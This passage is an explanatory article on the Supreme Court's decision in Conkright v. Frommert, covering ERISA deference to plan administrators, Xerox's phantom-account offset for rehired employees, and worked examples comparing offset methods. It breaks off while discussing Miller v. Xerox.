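# Conkright v. Frommert and whether deference survives an interpreter's earlier error

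## What does it mean for a court to defer to a pension plan administrator?

In *Conkright v. Frommert*, decided on April 21, 2010, the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to three that a pension plan administrator who makes one honest mistake in reading the plan should not lose the deference that courts would normally give to its later, related readings. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote a dissent, which Justices John Paul Stevens and Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined. Justice Sonia Sotomayor took no part.

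Conkright v. Frommert grew out of a dispute over the pensions of people who had left Xerox with a payout and later gone back to work there. Under American pension law, judges sometimes accept a plan administrator's reading of the plan even though they would have chosen a different one. A judge who defers asks whether the administrator's reading is reasonable and, if it is, accepts it.

### Pension plans and the people who run them

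The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) is the US federal law governing private employers' pension and benefit plans. Wells (2026), in *Chevron's Retirement and ERISA's Future*, traces its political origin to the carmaker Studebaker-Packard, which closed its plant in South Bend, Indiana, in 1963 and defaulted on its pension promises. Retirees and eligible workers aged sixty and over received their full pensions, while thousands of younger employees got a fraction or nothing. Congress eventually responded with minimum funding rules, disclosure requirements, legal duties for those who manage plans, a right for employees to sue, and a federal corporation to insure certain pensions. The U.S. Department of Labor counts 837,000 private pension plans in its fact sheet for fiscal 2025, *EBSA Restores $1.4 Billion to Employee Benefit Plans, Participants, and Beneficiaries*. Together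 with health and other welfare plans, they cover 155 million workers, retirees and dependents.

ERISA does not require employers to offer a plan. The U.S. Department of Labor's *FAQs about Retirement Plans and ERISA* explains that the law sets minimum standards for employers who choose to have one and generally lets them decide the size of the benefit. An employer who finds plans too expensive or unpredictable can decline to start one, and this possibility bears on most arguments about how closely courts should supervise plans.

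The Xerox dispute concerned a plan that sets each retiree's benefit by formula. In a simple example from the Labor Department, the pension equals 1 percent of the employee's average salary over the last five years, multiplied by years of service. The plan administrator is the person or body that runs the plan, applies the formula to each retiree and, if the plan says so, interprets the plan's terms. The administrator may be a company officer, an outside insurer or the employer itself. ERISA requires the administrator to decide claims solely in the interests of the plan's participants and beneficiaries, even if the administrator is also the company that pays the benefits.

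An employee who wants a benefit files a claim with the administrator. If the administrator refuses, it must give its reasons and allow an internal appeal, which the employee must generally finish before suing in federal court. The court then has a record that includes the administrator's explanation of what the plan means, and it must decide how much weight to give that explanation before it can rule on the claim.

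Deference matters mainly because plans are not always clear. Each plan has a formal written document, and ERISA also requires that participants receive a plain-language summary plan description. Neither can cover every possible career in advance. The Xerox plan ran to 81 pages and 139 sections, but the parties still fought for years over a calculation it did not spell out.

The leading case on deference arose from a gap in a plan run by the tire maker Firestone. The plan promised termination pay to employees "released because of a reduction in workforce", but the clause did not say whether the sale of a business counted. Late in 1980, Firestone sold the five plants of its Plastics Division to Occidental Petroleum, which rehired most of the roughly 500 salaried employees in the same positions and at the same pay. Six of them claimed termination pay. Firestone's own workforce had plainly shrunk,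 but the six had gone on working without interruption. Firestone, which was by operation of law the administrator of its own plan, decided that the sale was not a "reduction in workforce" and refused to pay.

### The rule of Firestone v. Bruch

In *Firestone Tire & Rubber Company v. Bruch* (1989), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor noted that ERISA does not tell courts how to review a plan administrator's refusal to pay benefits. Most federal courts had borrowed a lenient test from an older labor statute, upholding a refusal unless it was "arbitrary and capricious". Firestone wanted to keep that test, but O'Connor found it poorly suited to ERISA. Courts had needed it under the labor statute partly to claim jurisdiction over disappointed beneficiaries' lawsuits, and they no longer needed it for that purpose because ERISA gives employees an express right to sue.

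She turned instead to the law of trusts, from which Congress had taken much of ERISA's vocabulary. A trustee holds and manages property for someone else under a written instrument. When the parties disagree about what the instrument means, a court ordinarily interprets it without deferring to either side. But if the person who created the trust gave the trustee power to interpret doubtful terms, the court accepts the trustee's interpretation as long as it is reasonable.

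O'Connor applied both halves of the rule to benefit plans. By default, a court reviews the administrator's decision de novo, which means it decides the question afresh and gives the administrator's view no special weight. If the plan grants the administrator discretionary authority to construe its terms or determine who is eligible, the court must uphold the administrator's reading if it is reasonable. Lawyers call this second half Firestone deference. The Firestone company did not receive this deference because nothing in its termination pay plan gave the administrator such authority.

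The company had also warned that de novo review would bring more lawsuits and discourage employers from creating plans. O'Connor did not think the threat of litigation outweighed the reasons for the rule, and she observed that nothing stopped the parties from agreeing on narrower review. That observation has had large practical consequences, because a grant of discretion in the plan document is enough to change how a judge later reads the rest of it. Wells describes deferential review as dominant where the plan expressly delegates authority. Xerox's plan expressly gave its administrator general authority to construe the plan, and neither side in *Conkright* disputed that the administrator would normally receive deference.

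In 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended a better-known kind of deference, under which courts accepted federal agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. Firestone deference, which rests on the words of a private plan, remains in force. Wells points to the odd result that a court may now give less weight to the Labor Department's reading of ERISA than to an insurance company's reading of a plan it administers.

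### One clause under two standards

To see how much the choice of standard matters, suppose a plan contains this sentence: "A retiring employee receives each year 1 percent of final pay for every year of service." The plan does not define "final pay".

Maria retires on June 30 after exactly 20 years, so she is due 20 percent of her "final pay," however that term is interpreted. Her salary was $54,000 throughout the previous calendar year and rose to $60,000 on January 1. Over her career, her pay averaged $40,000 a year.

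"Final pay" could mean her annual salary rate on the day she left, which was $60,000. It could mean what she earned in her last twelve months, half at the old rate and half at the new, which was $57,000. It could also mean her earnings in the last complete calendar year, $54,000, which the payroll office has already finalized. A sensible person could defend any of these readings. But if the administrator used her career average of $40,000, the word "final" would have no meaning, although other plans might sensibly base a pension on that average.

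Finally, suppose a judge studies the plan and thinks the twelve-month reading is the best of the four. The table shows Maria's yearly pension under each reading the administrator might have adopted, and what she receives after she sues.

| Administrator's reading of "final pay" | Pension on that reading | Result under de novo review | Result under Firestone deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary rate on the last day | $12,000 | $11,400 | $12,000 |
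| Earnings in the last twelve months | $11,400 | $11,400 | $11,400 |
| Earnings in the last calendar year | $10,800 | $11,400 | $10,800 |
| Average pay over the whole career | $8,000 | $11,400 | The court rejects the reading |

Under de novo review, the judge gives no weight to the administrator's choice. The judge looks at the wording, the rest of the document and any other evidence of what its makers intended, and then awards $11,400. The administrator wins such a case only if it chose the reading that the judge finds best.

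Under Firestone deference the judge does not have to find the best reading. If the administrator chose the last calendar year, Maria receives $10,800, and her lawyer gains nothing by proving that the twelve-month reading is somewhat better. She would have to show that the calendar-year reading is unreasonable, and it isn't. The standard of review has cost her $600 a year for the rest of her life. (Had the administrator chosen the last-day rate, deference would have protected the more generous figure, though in that case Maria would hardly have sued.)

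The career-average reading in the bottom row fails under both standards because a grant of discretion lets an administrator choose only among reasonable readings. As Roberts wrote in *Conkright*, a deferential standard does not mean the administrator will prevail.

Judges can disagree about which readings of a plan are reasonable. In the Xerox litigation, a trial judge upheld the administrator's first reading, but an appeals court then found it unreasonable.

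### Abuse of discretion without dishonesty

Courts call the deferential standard review for "abuse of discretion", and some still say "arbitrary and capricious" for much the same test. Both phrases sound like accusations. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, once called "abuse of discretion" "a phrase which sounds worse than it really is". The court was discussing trial judges' rulings, but the remark applies equally to plan administrators.

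An abuse of discretion is a decision outside the range of reasonable choices, even if it was made in good faith. The administrator who gave Maria a career-average pension may have studied the plan for weeks, taken legal advice and sincerely believed that the employer had always meant it that way. The reading would still be an abuse of discretion, because the test is whether the reading itself is reasonable. Breyer's dissent in *Conkright* cites a standard restatement of trust law, under which a court may step in when a trustee's decision is unreasonable even though the trustee made it in good faith.

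Dishonesty is a separate and more serious matter because it gives a court reason to doubt how the administrator will behave next time. No lower court had found dishonesty in the Xerox case. The appeals court had held that the administrator's first reading was arbitrary and capricious, but Roberts could still call it a "single honest mistake" without contradicting that ruling.

An administrator does not lose deference just because it has a financial stake in the outcome. In *Metropolitan Life Insurance v. Glenn* (2008), the Supreme Court held, in an opinion by Justice Breyer, that an insurer that both decided and paid claims had a conflict of interest but was still owed deference. Judges must weigh the conflict as one factor in deciding whether the administrator abused its discretion. The conflict counts for more if the administrator has a history of biased decisions and for less if it has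 taken active steps to prevent bias.

These rules don't cover who chooses next when a court has rejected an administrator's reading. Suppose the administrator did begin with the career average, and Maria sued and won. Three reasonable readings remain, and the administrator now proposes the last calendar year. If deference continues, the judge must accept $10,800, but if the first error ended it, the judge may award $11,400. The federal appeals court in the Xerox case had allowed the trial judge to choose. The Supreme Court's majority held that the judge should have asked only whether the administrator's second reading was reasonable.

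## How did Xerox's administrator misread the plan, and what did it propose next?

The dispute involved about a hundred Xerox employees who had taken a lump sum when they first left the company and were later rehired. As they approached retirement again, the administrator had to decide how much to reduce their new pensions to account for the earlier payouts. Both sides accepted that there should be some reduction. The plan counts a rehired employee's earlier years as well as the later ones, so a full pension on top of the payout would pay for the earlier years twice.

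### Three formulas and a missing method

Xerox's Retirement Income Guarantee Plan pays a retiree the largest of three benefits. In his dissent in *Conkright v. Frommert* (2010), Breyer calls them the pension, the cash account and the investment account.

The yearly pension is 1.4 percent of the employee's average salary over the five best-paid years, multiplied by years of service up to thirty. Someone who averaged $50,000 and worked for thirty years would get $21,000 a year. Xerox credits the cash account with 5 percent of salary each year, and the balance earns interest at one percentage point above the one-year Treasury bill rate. The investment account holds Xerox's contributions to a profit-sharing plan that it ended in 1989, and the returns on them.

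At retirement the administrator converts each account into an annuity, a regular payment for life. In Breyer's illustration, a rate of 7 percent turns a $200,000 cash account into $14,000 a year and a $400,000 investment account into $28,000 a year. An employee with those balances and the $21,000 pension would receive $28,000 a year, the largest of the three amounts.

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asks the Supreme Court to hear the case, Xerox's lawyers Ryan, Clemens and colleagues (2008) call this a "floor-offset" arrangement. The pension formula guarantees a minimum, and employees whose accounts exceed it keep the gain.

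Employees who took a lump sum had emptied their accounts. When they returned, the cash account started again at zero, and the investment account received little or no new money because Xerox was closing the profit-sharing plan. That left the pension formula, which credited every year worked, as the valuable one for most of them. Its value depended on the size of the deduction for the old payout.

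Before 1989, the plan documents set out a method for that deduction. Xerox then redesigned the plan and left the method out of the new text. Section 9.6, headed "Nonduplication of Benefits", provided that a returning employee's benefit would be "offset by the accrued benefit attributable to such distribution". This could mean the amount Xerox had paid out, the pension that amount could have bought, or what it would have been worth if it had stayed invested. Xerox told the Supreme Court that it had omitted the method inadvertently. Its administrator kept using the old method, known as the phantom account.

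### How the phantom account worked

The phantom account was a hypothetical balance. The administrator calculated what the employee's lump sum would have grown to if it had never been withdrawn from Xerox's funds. It then used that figure twice, first to choose the largest benefit and again as the deduction.

The appendix to Breyer's dissent follows a fictional employee, John, through the steps. John works at Xerox from 1970 to 1980 and leaves with $140,000. He returns in January 1989, earns $50,000 a year, and retires at the end of 1993. Breyer assumes that every balance grows by 5 percent a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, he also treats a yearly payment as lasting forever, which at 5 percent makes it worth twenty times the yearly amount.

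The administrator first adds thirteen years of growth to John's $140,000 payout, which brings it to about $264,000. This is his phantom account.

The administrator then compares John's benefits. The pension formula, applied to all fifteen years, gives $50,000 × 1.4 percent × 15, or $10,500 a year, which is worth $210,000. Xerox has actually credited only $13,800 to John's cash account since his return, but the administrator adds the phantom $264,000, for a total of $277,800. Because that exceeds the pension's value, John's benefit will come from the cash account.

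The administrator then subtracts the phantom money again, reasoning that John received his share in 1980. This leaves the real $13,800, which pays about $690 a year. If Xerox had treated John as a new employee in 1989 and ignored his first ten years, the pension formula would have given him at least $3,500 a year.

Some algebra shows why he does so badly. Let P be the value of the pension, A the real account and H the phantom account. The administrator picks the larger of P and A + H, then subtracts H. (It subtracts H even when the pension is larger, as the Second Circuit explained in *Frommert v. Conkright* (2013).) The result is always the larger of P − H and A. In effect, the administrator subtracts the entire phantom account from the pension, and the employee gets the real account instead if that is worth more than what remains. John's first ten years add $140,000 to the value of his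 pension, but the administrator then subtracts $264,000 for the phantom account.

Paul Frommert did even worse. *Frommert v. Conkright* (2004), trial judge Larimer's first ruling on the phantom account, gives Frommert's figures. He worked at Xerox from 1960 until January 1986, left with a lump sum of about $146,000, and returned in November 1989. In 1996 his annual benefits statement showed a pension of $2,482 a month at age 65. Later that year Xerox sent him a projection of $5.31 a month.

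The administrator had calculated an investment-account benefit of $3,125 a month, nearly all of it from the phantom account. This was more than the $2,482 from the pension formula, so the administrator used it, then subtracted $3,120 for the old payout. (Some court papers give the pension figure as $2,842, apparently because someone swapped two digits.) Frommert wrote to the company's benefits director that the news "came as a shock". Xerox treated his memo as a claim for additional benefits and denied it.

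Xerox justified the method in its 1998 summary plan description, explaining that the phantom account put employees who had taken a payout on the same level as those whose money had stayed in the plan. John did have $140,000 in 1980, and if he had earned the same return as Xerox's funds, he would have had the $264,000 too. But a former employee deciding in 1989 whether to return to Xerox could not have learned any of this from the plan or its summary.

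### One judge accepts the reading and an appeals court rejects it

The employees sued in the federal district court for western New York, but sources disagree on the date. Breyer dates the suit to 1999. Larimer's 2004 opinion gives November 24, 1999, although another passage in it refers to 2000. Larimer's 2011 opinion, also called *Frommert v. Conkright*, gives June 2000.

In July 2004 Larimer ruled for Xerox. Applying Firestone deference, he asked only whether the administrator's reading was arbitrary and capricious, and decided it was not. The pre-1989 plan had contained a phantom account, the administrator had applied that method consistently ever since, and the 1989 text still barred duplicate benefits. He thought an administrator could reasonably conclude from this that the old method continued.

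Larimer also doubted that the 1989 text governed these claims. Xerox had added language about phantom balances to the plan during the 1990s, and he thought the version in force when the administrator decided a claim should apply. Xerox had described the method to employees in a 1995 document. Even if that notice came late, he saw no harm in it, because most of the employees had stayed at the company after learning how the method worked.

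The Second Circuit overturned this ruling on January 6, 2006, in *Frommert v. Conkright*. Garaufis (2006), writing for the court, rejected the idea that a company could leave an important term out of its plan for years, restore it, and then apply it to the years in between. Pension rights build up as people work, so a later version of the plan could not take away what employees had earned under an earlier one. He held that the administrator's view that the plan had always included the phantom account was unreasonable under either standard of review.

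Garaufis also found that Xerox had failed to give proper notice. He relied on *Layaou v. Xerox*, which the same court had decided in 2001 in an opinion by Sonia Sotomayor, then one of its judges. The phantom account had cut Layaou's expected benefit from $924 to $124. In the summary plan description, Xerox had told him only that his benefit "may also be reduced" if he had previously left and received a distribution. An employee reading that would not have guessed that Xerox also meant to deduct thirteen or twenty years of hypothetical investment growth on the distribution.

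Two other ERISA rules limited what Xerox could do. An employer must give employees written notice before an amendment that significantly slows the growth of their future benefits, and at the time the law required at least fifteen days. An employer also may not use an amendment to reduce benefits that employees have already earned. The 1998 summary was the first to explain the phantom account in full, so Xerox could apply the method only to people it rehired after that.

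Garaufis also did not accept that the employees' staying showed they had suffered no harm. He pointed out that people weigh salary, seniority and job satisfaction as well as their pensions, and that by 1995 these employees had already worked for years under terms they did not know about.

The court sent the case back to Larimer, who was to use "an appropriate pre-amendment calculation". Garaufis suggested drawing on "equitable principles", or considerations of fairness, and admitted that the task would be difficult because the old terms were so ambiguous. He did not say whether the administrator should have another chance to interpret them.

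### The fixed-interest offset

In an affidavit dated June 26, 2006, the administrator, Lawrence Becker, proposed a fixed-interest offset that did not depend on how Xerox's funds had performed after an employee left. Becker would take the employee's earlier payout, apply an interest rate fixed at the time of payment, and convert the result to an annuity beginning at the normal retirement age of 65. He would subtract that annuity from the pension and compare the remainder with the employee's real accounts. The interest rates would come from the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, the federal insurer of pensions, and be capped at 8.5 percent a year.

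The Second Circuit later identified two differences between this method and the phantom account. Becker had replaced investment returns with a benchmark rate and made the deduction before comparing the three benefits rather than after. In Breyer's simplified setting, only the change of rate affects the pension. If F is the payout plus fixed interest, the employee receives the larger of P − F and A, which is the phantom account's result with F in place of H.

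Changing the rate was still a real concession. Roberts noted in his majority opinion that the fixed-interest method used only information available when Xerox made the payout. An employee could have known the rate on the day they left, while the phantom account could grow with the stock market for decades.

Becker's reading also had more support in the text. Ryan and colleagues began with the phrase "accrued benefit" in Section 9.6, which was in the 1989 plan. The plan defines an accrued benefit as a benefit payable at normal retirement age. To subtract the accrued benefit attributable to a payout, they argued, the administrator must find the pension with the same present value as that payout (its "actuarial equivalent"). This argument does not resolve the complaint about notice, though, because the old summary plan description gave employees no more notice of fixed interest than of phantom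 accounts.

The administrator, Becker, had not given up the phantom account entirely. In the US government's Supreme Court brief supporting the employees, *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*, Greenfield, Hauser and colleagues (2009) point out that he meant the fixed-interest offset only for benefits earned before the 1998 amendments and would have kept the phantom account for benefits the same employees earned later.

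Xerox also offered a fallback, which was to treat the employees as if it had first hired them when they returned, ignoring both their earlier service and their earlier payout. Courts eventually ordered a version of this, the new-hire remedy, after rejecting the fixed-interest offset. The employees proposed the nominal offset, which counted all their years of service and subtracted only the dollars originally paid. As an alternative, they proposed adjusting the payout upward, but by a different calculation from Becker's.

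### The judge chooses the nominal offset

Larimer held a two-day hearing at which witnesses discussed the financial and actuarial merits of the various methods. In his ruling, *Frommert v. Conkright* (2007), he put most of that testimony aside. He said his job was to interpret the plan as written and ask what a reasonable employee would have understood, and that he was "not charged with writing a sound retirement plan". Three years earlier he had relied on much the same principle in Xerox's favor, writing that a court should not try to improve on the plan the company had adopted.

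With the phantom account gone, Larimer found "virtually nothing" in the plan or its summary about how to make the deduction. Employees who had no notice of the phantom account also had no notice of the other adjustments that witnesses had suggested. He resolved the ambiguity against Xerox, which had written the documents and had a duty to make them clear. He thought that subtracting the original payout was simple, was enough to prevent a windfall, and was what an employee would most likely have expected. Larimer had taken the same approach when Layaou's case came back to him in 2004, so later opinions call this nominal offset the "Layaou offset".

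Larimer's reasoning about employees' expectations is partly persuasive. Someone told only that a past payout may reduce a pension would probably think first of the amount on the check. But it is less clear that they would rule out interest, and the Supreme Court's majority later objected that the nominal offset ignored the time value of money. Larimer did not ask whether Becker's reading was also reasonable, and he acknowledged in his 2011 opinion that he had interpreted the plan de novo.

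On July 24, 2008, the Second Circuit affirmed Larimer's choice of method. It treated the choice as a remedy for an ERISA violation, so it reviewed only for abuse of discretion, and it considered the nominal offset one of several reasonable alternatives. Xerox argued that Larimer should have deferred to Becker, but the court said it knew of no authority requiring deference to the "mere opinion" of an administrator who had already construed the same terms in a way that violated ERISA. The court thus let the trial judge choose among reasonable methods after denying the administrator that freedom.

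In its petition to the Supreme Court, Xerox challenged both parts of that result. Ryan and colleagues argued that the plan gave the administrator authority to interpret its terms, and not only when deciding employees' formal claims, so courts should also defer to an interpretation submitted during a lawsuit. They also warned that courts might apply different rules to the same plan if each judge could choose any reasonable method. The employees argued that the administrator had already used its discretion on this clause and abused it.

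### Four methods applied to one employee

In Breyer's example, John earns $50,000 a year in both periods, so the nominal offset and the new-hire remedy both give exactly $3,500 a year. Most people earn less at the start of their careers, so the comparison below lowers John's salary to $20,000 for his first ten years to show how far apart the methods are. The comparison is the writer's own, not a court's. By 1980 John has earned a pension of $20,000 × 1.4 percent × 10, or $2,800 a year, and Xerox pays him its value, $56,000.

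The rest of John's career is the same as in Breyer's example. He returns in 1989, earns $50,000 a year for five years and retires at the end of 1993. The pension formula uses his five best years, so before any deduction it still gives $10,500 a year, worth $210,000. The table uses Breyer's 5 percent to convert between lump sums and yearly payments. It assumes that Xerox's funds grew by 10 percent a year and that the fixed interest rate is 8.5 percent, the highest Becker's cap would allow.

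| Method | Amount taken from $210,000 | Amount left | Yearly pension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal offset | $56,000, the original payout | $154,000 | $7,700 |
| New-hire remedy | $140,000, the credit for his first ten years | $70,000 | $3,500 |
| Fixed-interest offset | $56,000 × 1.085¹³, about $161,700 | about $48,300 | about $2,400 |
| Phantom account | $56,000 × 1.10¹³, about $193,300 | about $16,700 | about $830 |

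In the phantom account row, John's real account holds about $15,300, and adding the phantom balance brings it to about $208,600. The pension is slightly larger, at $210,000, so the administrator starts with the pension and subtracts the phantom balance from it.

Both of Xerox's own methods leave this John with less than a new employee would get, but that depends on the interest rate. His first ten years add $140,000 to the value of his pension, because the formula now credits them at his later salary. A payout of $56,000 takes thirteen years to reach $140,000 at about 7.3 percent. If the rate is higher than that, his earlier service costs him money, and if it is lower he gains from it. With a fixed rate of 5 percent, Becker's method would pay him about $5,200 a year, well above the new-hire figure. (The conversion rate matters too, and the real method used annuities that begin at 65, so the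 table cannot predict what any actual plaintiff would have received.)

The yearly pension also leaves out what John could have earned on the $56,000. If he had invested it at 10 percent, he would have about $193,300 by the end of 1993, which would pay him about $9,670 a year. With the $830 from the phantom account method, he would receive $10,500, exactly what a colleague with the same credited service and no payout would receive. Under the nominal offset, he would have more than $17,000. This is the strongest argument for some kind of interest adjustment. But if John had spent the money on a house or earned 3 percent at a bank, the phantom account would still have reduced his pension for returns he never earned.

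## Why did the majority say one honest mistake does not end deference?

Roberts opened the Supreme Court's opinion with "People make mistakes" and asked only whether a plan administrator who makes an honest one should lose the deference he would otherwise receive. He found nothing in the Court's earlier cases, the Xerox plan or trust law that required taking deference away, and he thought Congress's purposes in passing ERISA counted against it. The Court did not decide which of the four methods was best.

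### Precedent and the words of the plan

The Second Circuit had in effect made an exception to Firestone deference for administrators who had already misread the same plan terms. Roberts called this a "one-strike-and-you're-out" approach, borrowing the phrase from Xerox's brief. He had used much the same words with the government's lawyer at oral argument on January 20, 2010.

Roberts first argued that O'Connor had set out a broad standard in *Firestone* without suggesting that courts could add exceptions as they went along. That is true, but it doesn't settle much, because the Firestone company had no interpretive authority under its plan and O'Connor had no occasion to ask what happens when an administrator misuses such authority. She also quoted a trust-law rule that lets courts step in to prevent an abuse of discretion. Greenfield and colleagues relied on that rule in the government's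 brief for the employees and noted that the Court had never directly addressed deference to a fallback reading.

Roberts next compared the Xerox case with *Glenn*, in which the Court had kept deference for an insurer that both decided and paid claims. He wrote that if a standing conflict of interest doesn't remove deference, it is hard to see why a single honest mistake should. The comparison has some force, since a conflict can affect every claim an administrator decides, while a mistake may happen only once. But a conflict is only a reason to suspect bad decisions, and here a court had already found the administrator's reading unreasonable. Under *Glenn*, judges must also weigh a conflict when they review a decision, so the case would equally support weighing the earlier error. Greenfield and colleagues pointed out that the Court in *Glenn* affirmed a ruling ordering the insurer to reinstate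 the benefits.

Roberts's majority opinion and Breyer's dissent in *Conkright* quoted the same passage of *Glenn*. Roberts read it as a warning against special procedural rules that add time and expense. Breyer, who had written *Glenn*, argued that abuses of discretion are too varied for a "one-size-fits-all" procedure, and he considered a fixed rule of deference after every honest mistake to be one.

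At oral argument, Roberts had compared Xerox's administrators to trial judges, noting that appeals courts regularly find that a judge abused his discretion and then send the case back to him. He asked whether the employees thought the administrators were "discretion abusers" who could never be trusted with the next provision. Unlike a neutral trial judge, however, the administrators were parties to the lawsuit.

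The argument from the plan's wording was stronger than the argument from *Firestone* because it concerns second readings in particular. The Xerox plan authorizes the administrator to "[c]onstrue the Plan", and Roberts found nothing in that wording to limit the power to first attempts. An administrator must keep interpreting the plan as new claims arrive, and an employer would be unlikely to want the power to end at the first error. Ryan and colleagues had added that a 1993 version of the plan expressly gave the administrator power to resolve ambiguities.

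But the plan also does not specify what a judge may do after an administrator has abused that power. Authority to interpret a plan does not obviously include authority to choose the remedy for misinterpreting it. Trust law might have filled the gap, but Roberts found its authorities divided. The employees had themselves said in their brief that the Court need not resolve that dispute, and he decided the case on ERISA's purposes.

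### Why employers' interests counted

Employers don't have to offer benefit plans, so Roberts drew on earlier decisions that describe ERISA as a "careful balancing" between enforcing employees' rights and encouraging employers to create plans. On this view, a rule that burdens employers can also harm employees by discouraging employers from offering plans.

The ERISA Industry Committee and American Benefits Council (2009), two groups that represent large employers, had warned the Court that some companies might reconsider their plans if judges refused to defer. Greenfield and colleagues thought this unlikely because the exception applied only after an administrator had read the plan unreasonably, and an employer who disliked the resulting judgment could amend the plan for the future. They also noted that O'Connor had heard a similar warning in *Firestone* and still made de novo review the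 default.

Roberts said that deference serves the interests of efficiency, predictability and uniformity. The employees and the government accepted all three but argued that deference mattered less once an administrator had adopted an unreasonable reading. Roberts answered that the interests "do not suddenly disappear" after one honest mistake. That is true, but deferring may now be riskier, because the court knows the administrator has already adopted one unreasonable reading. His argument therefore depends on how much each interest matters in a dispute over a second reading.

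### Efficiency

Deference encourages people to settle disputes inside the plan, which costs less than going to court. Roberts wrote that if Larimer had deferred in the Xerox case, he would have had to ask only whether Becker's fixed-interest offset was reasonable, and after that "the case might well have been over". Because Larimer declined to defer, he had to answer the harder question of how best to read the plan.

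This saving is probably modest. A judge who checks whether a reading is reasonable still has to study the plan, and the case ends only if the judge finds the reading reasonable. The argument also applies to every reading, whether it is the first or the second.

Deference can also prolong a case, because a judge who rejects an administrator's second reading may have to wait for a third instead of choosing a method and ending the case, subject to appeal. At oral argument, Justice Antonin Scalia imagined a court telling an administrator, "You've got it wrong, Sam; go back and do it again", and then having to repeat it. Robert Long, who argued for Xerox's administrators, replied that such cases would be rare and that the same rule had applied in trust law for decades.

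Roberts also argued that the exception itself would be inefficient. It applied only when an administrator construed the "same terms" again or decided the "same issue", and the parties in this case could not agree whether Becker had done so. Long said that Becker faced a new question, which was what the rest of the plan meant once the court had ruled out the phantom account. Peter Stris, for the employees, said that Becker was still interpreting Section 9.6 and had merely looked at a few more pages. Scalia agreed with Long, saying that if a court strikes pages 1 and 2 from a contract, the meaning of the remaining pages is a different question.

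Stris conceded that Becker's task was "slightly different" the second time, so Xerox could say that the legal question was new. But Stris argued that little had changed for his clients. He told the justices that the phantom account added $17 million in undisclosed growth to the old payouts, and that Becker's new method would have added $16 million.

Even if the issue was the same, the exception allowed a judge to withhold deference but did not require it. Justice Samuel Alito asked how a judge should decide. Stris said it mattered whether the question was identical, whether facts remained in dispute, and how serious the error was. An administrator who took 33 days to make a decision due in 30 would have a better claim to a second chance than Xerox did. He also thought it relevant that the administrator had not asked for the case back. Roberts later cited this part of the transcript against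 the employees, writing that their approach would have judges weigh "an indeterminate number of factors".

Here Roberts did have an argument specific to second readings, because courts need to ask whether an issue has returned only after a first reading has failed. But the majority's rule requires a judge to decide first whether the mistake was honest, and Breyer predicted appeals over that. Neither side offered evidence about which question would cause more litigation. Roberts's rule may well cause less in practice, since many employees will have no grounds for alleging bad faith, but the Xerox case alone is not enough to show this.

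Roberts raised another argument only from the bench. An administrator might say that a clause means A, but that if the court rejects A, other provisions should be read to mean B. Stris thought that B would probably receive deference if the administrator offered both readings together. Roberts found it odd to favor an administrator who lists every reading it can think of over one who gives only its best. B is equally reasonable whether it is offered with A or later. The government's lawyer avoided the inconsistency by saying that no court would have to defer to B in either case, because otherwise an administrator could submit ten readings, starting with its favorite. But under that rule, an administrator gains nothing by admitting that a clause is ambiguous.

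### Predictability and the actuaries

Deference lets an employer rely on its administrator's expertise and worry less about what a judge might do. Roberts gave Larimer's nominal offset as his example of an unwelcome surprise. The offset ignored the time value of money, the principle that a sum today is worth more than the same sum later because its owner can invest it. Roberts wrote, "In the actuarial world, this is heresy, and highly unforeseeable."

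Roberts relied on a brief from a group of chief actuaries. Actuaries calculate what a pension plan will owe and whether it can pay. According to Roberts, they told the Court that they had never seen a plan like Xerox's that made no adjustment for the time value of money. Breyer asked, "Up until this time?" when Long said at oral argument that none of them had seen such a plan in their careers.

Some evidence for the actuaries' view came from the employees' side. Their actuarial expert had testified that fairness required some recognition of the time value of money. Greenfield and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that plans like Xerox's typically adjust for it, citing the Internal Revenue Service and the Treasury. Stris said he would not defend the nominal offset as what the parties would have agreed to with full information. Roberts added that the nominal offset would leave the rehired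 employees better off than colleagues who had never left. He wrote that an administrator has a duty to preserve the plan's limited assets for everyone, and that deference to administrators helps prevent such windfalls.

Greenfield and colleagues disputed the word "windfall". They argued that an employer might choose to deduct only the original payout to attract skilled former employees, because people who had never left did not need the incentive and new employees lacked the experience. Long called the suggestion that Xerox had done this "absolutely ridiculous" and said he knew of no case in which it had happened. So a plan could lawfully work this way, but there was little reason to think that Xerox had meant its plan to.

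The actuaries were describing what pension professionals would expect. Larimer had asked what an ordinary employee would expect after reading Xerox's documents, and the actuaries had no special knowledge of that. Xerox could also predict that an actuary would add interest to an old payout, but an employee with only the old summary could not have worked out the size of the reduction under any of the proposed methods.

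Larimer's choice also does not show that judges in general choose badly. It is a single example, and the administrator's phantom account was a bad choice too. A judge could also dislike the nominal offset without accepting Roberts's rule. Breyer, for example, called the offset "a pretty big windfall" at oral argument and then wrote the dissent.

The courts had another way to correct Larimer. An appeals court normally reviews a trial judge's interpretation of a plan de novo, so the Second Circuit could have replaced his reading with a better one. It did not because it treated his choice as a remedy, and Xerox had also asked the Supreme Court to review that treatment. Long began his argument by saying that Becker's interpretation should prevail even under de novo review. If he was right, de novo review would have removed the "heresy" without any deference to Becker.

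A narrower argument for deference is that an employer knows its administrator and can expect him to follow ordinary actuarial practice, whereas it cannot choose the judge. But this assumes that the administrator reads the plan reliably, and the first error gives some reason to doubt that, depending on the kind of error. Roberts stressed that plans are long and complicated, and an honest mistake about one section may be weak evidence of how well the administrator will read the next. The Second Circuit had viewed this error more seriously because it found that Xerox had also broken ERISA's rules on notice and on cutting benefits already earned.

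### Uniformity and Miller v. Xerox

Xerox has employees in many states, and ERISA lets them sue where the plan is administered, where the breach took place or where a defendant can be found. If each court interprets the plan for itself, two people with the same career may receive different pensions. The ERISA Industry Committee and American Benefits Council gave the example of colleagues in New York and Los Angeles, and added that courts might treat even two people in New York differently.

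The actuaries went further and argued, according to Roberts, that it is impossible to determine whether a plan is solvent if it means different things in different places. That seems too strong once the rulings are known, because an actuary could then value the benefits of each group of employees separately. Before then, though, nobody knows which ruling will apply to which employees.

Roberts thought Xerox might already have this problem because of a California case, *Miller v. Xerox Corp*, in which Thomas (2006) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. Three Xerox employees had taken lump sums in 1983 and returned to the company between 1987 and 1989. The phantom account reduced Thomas Sudduth's projected pension from $1,679 a month to $83, Denton Allen's from $2,059 to $263, and Waldamar Miller's from $2,878 to $555.

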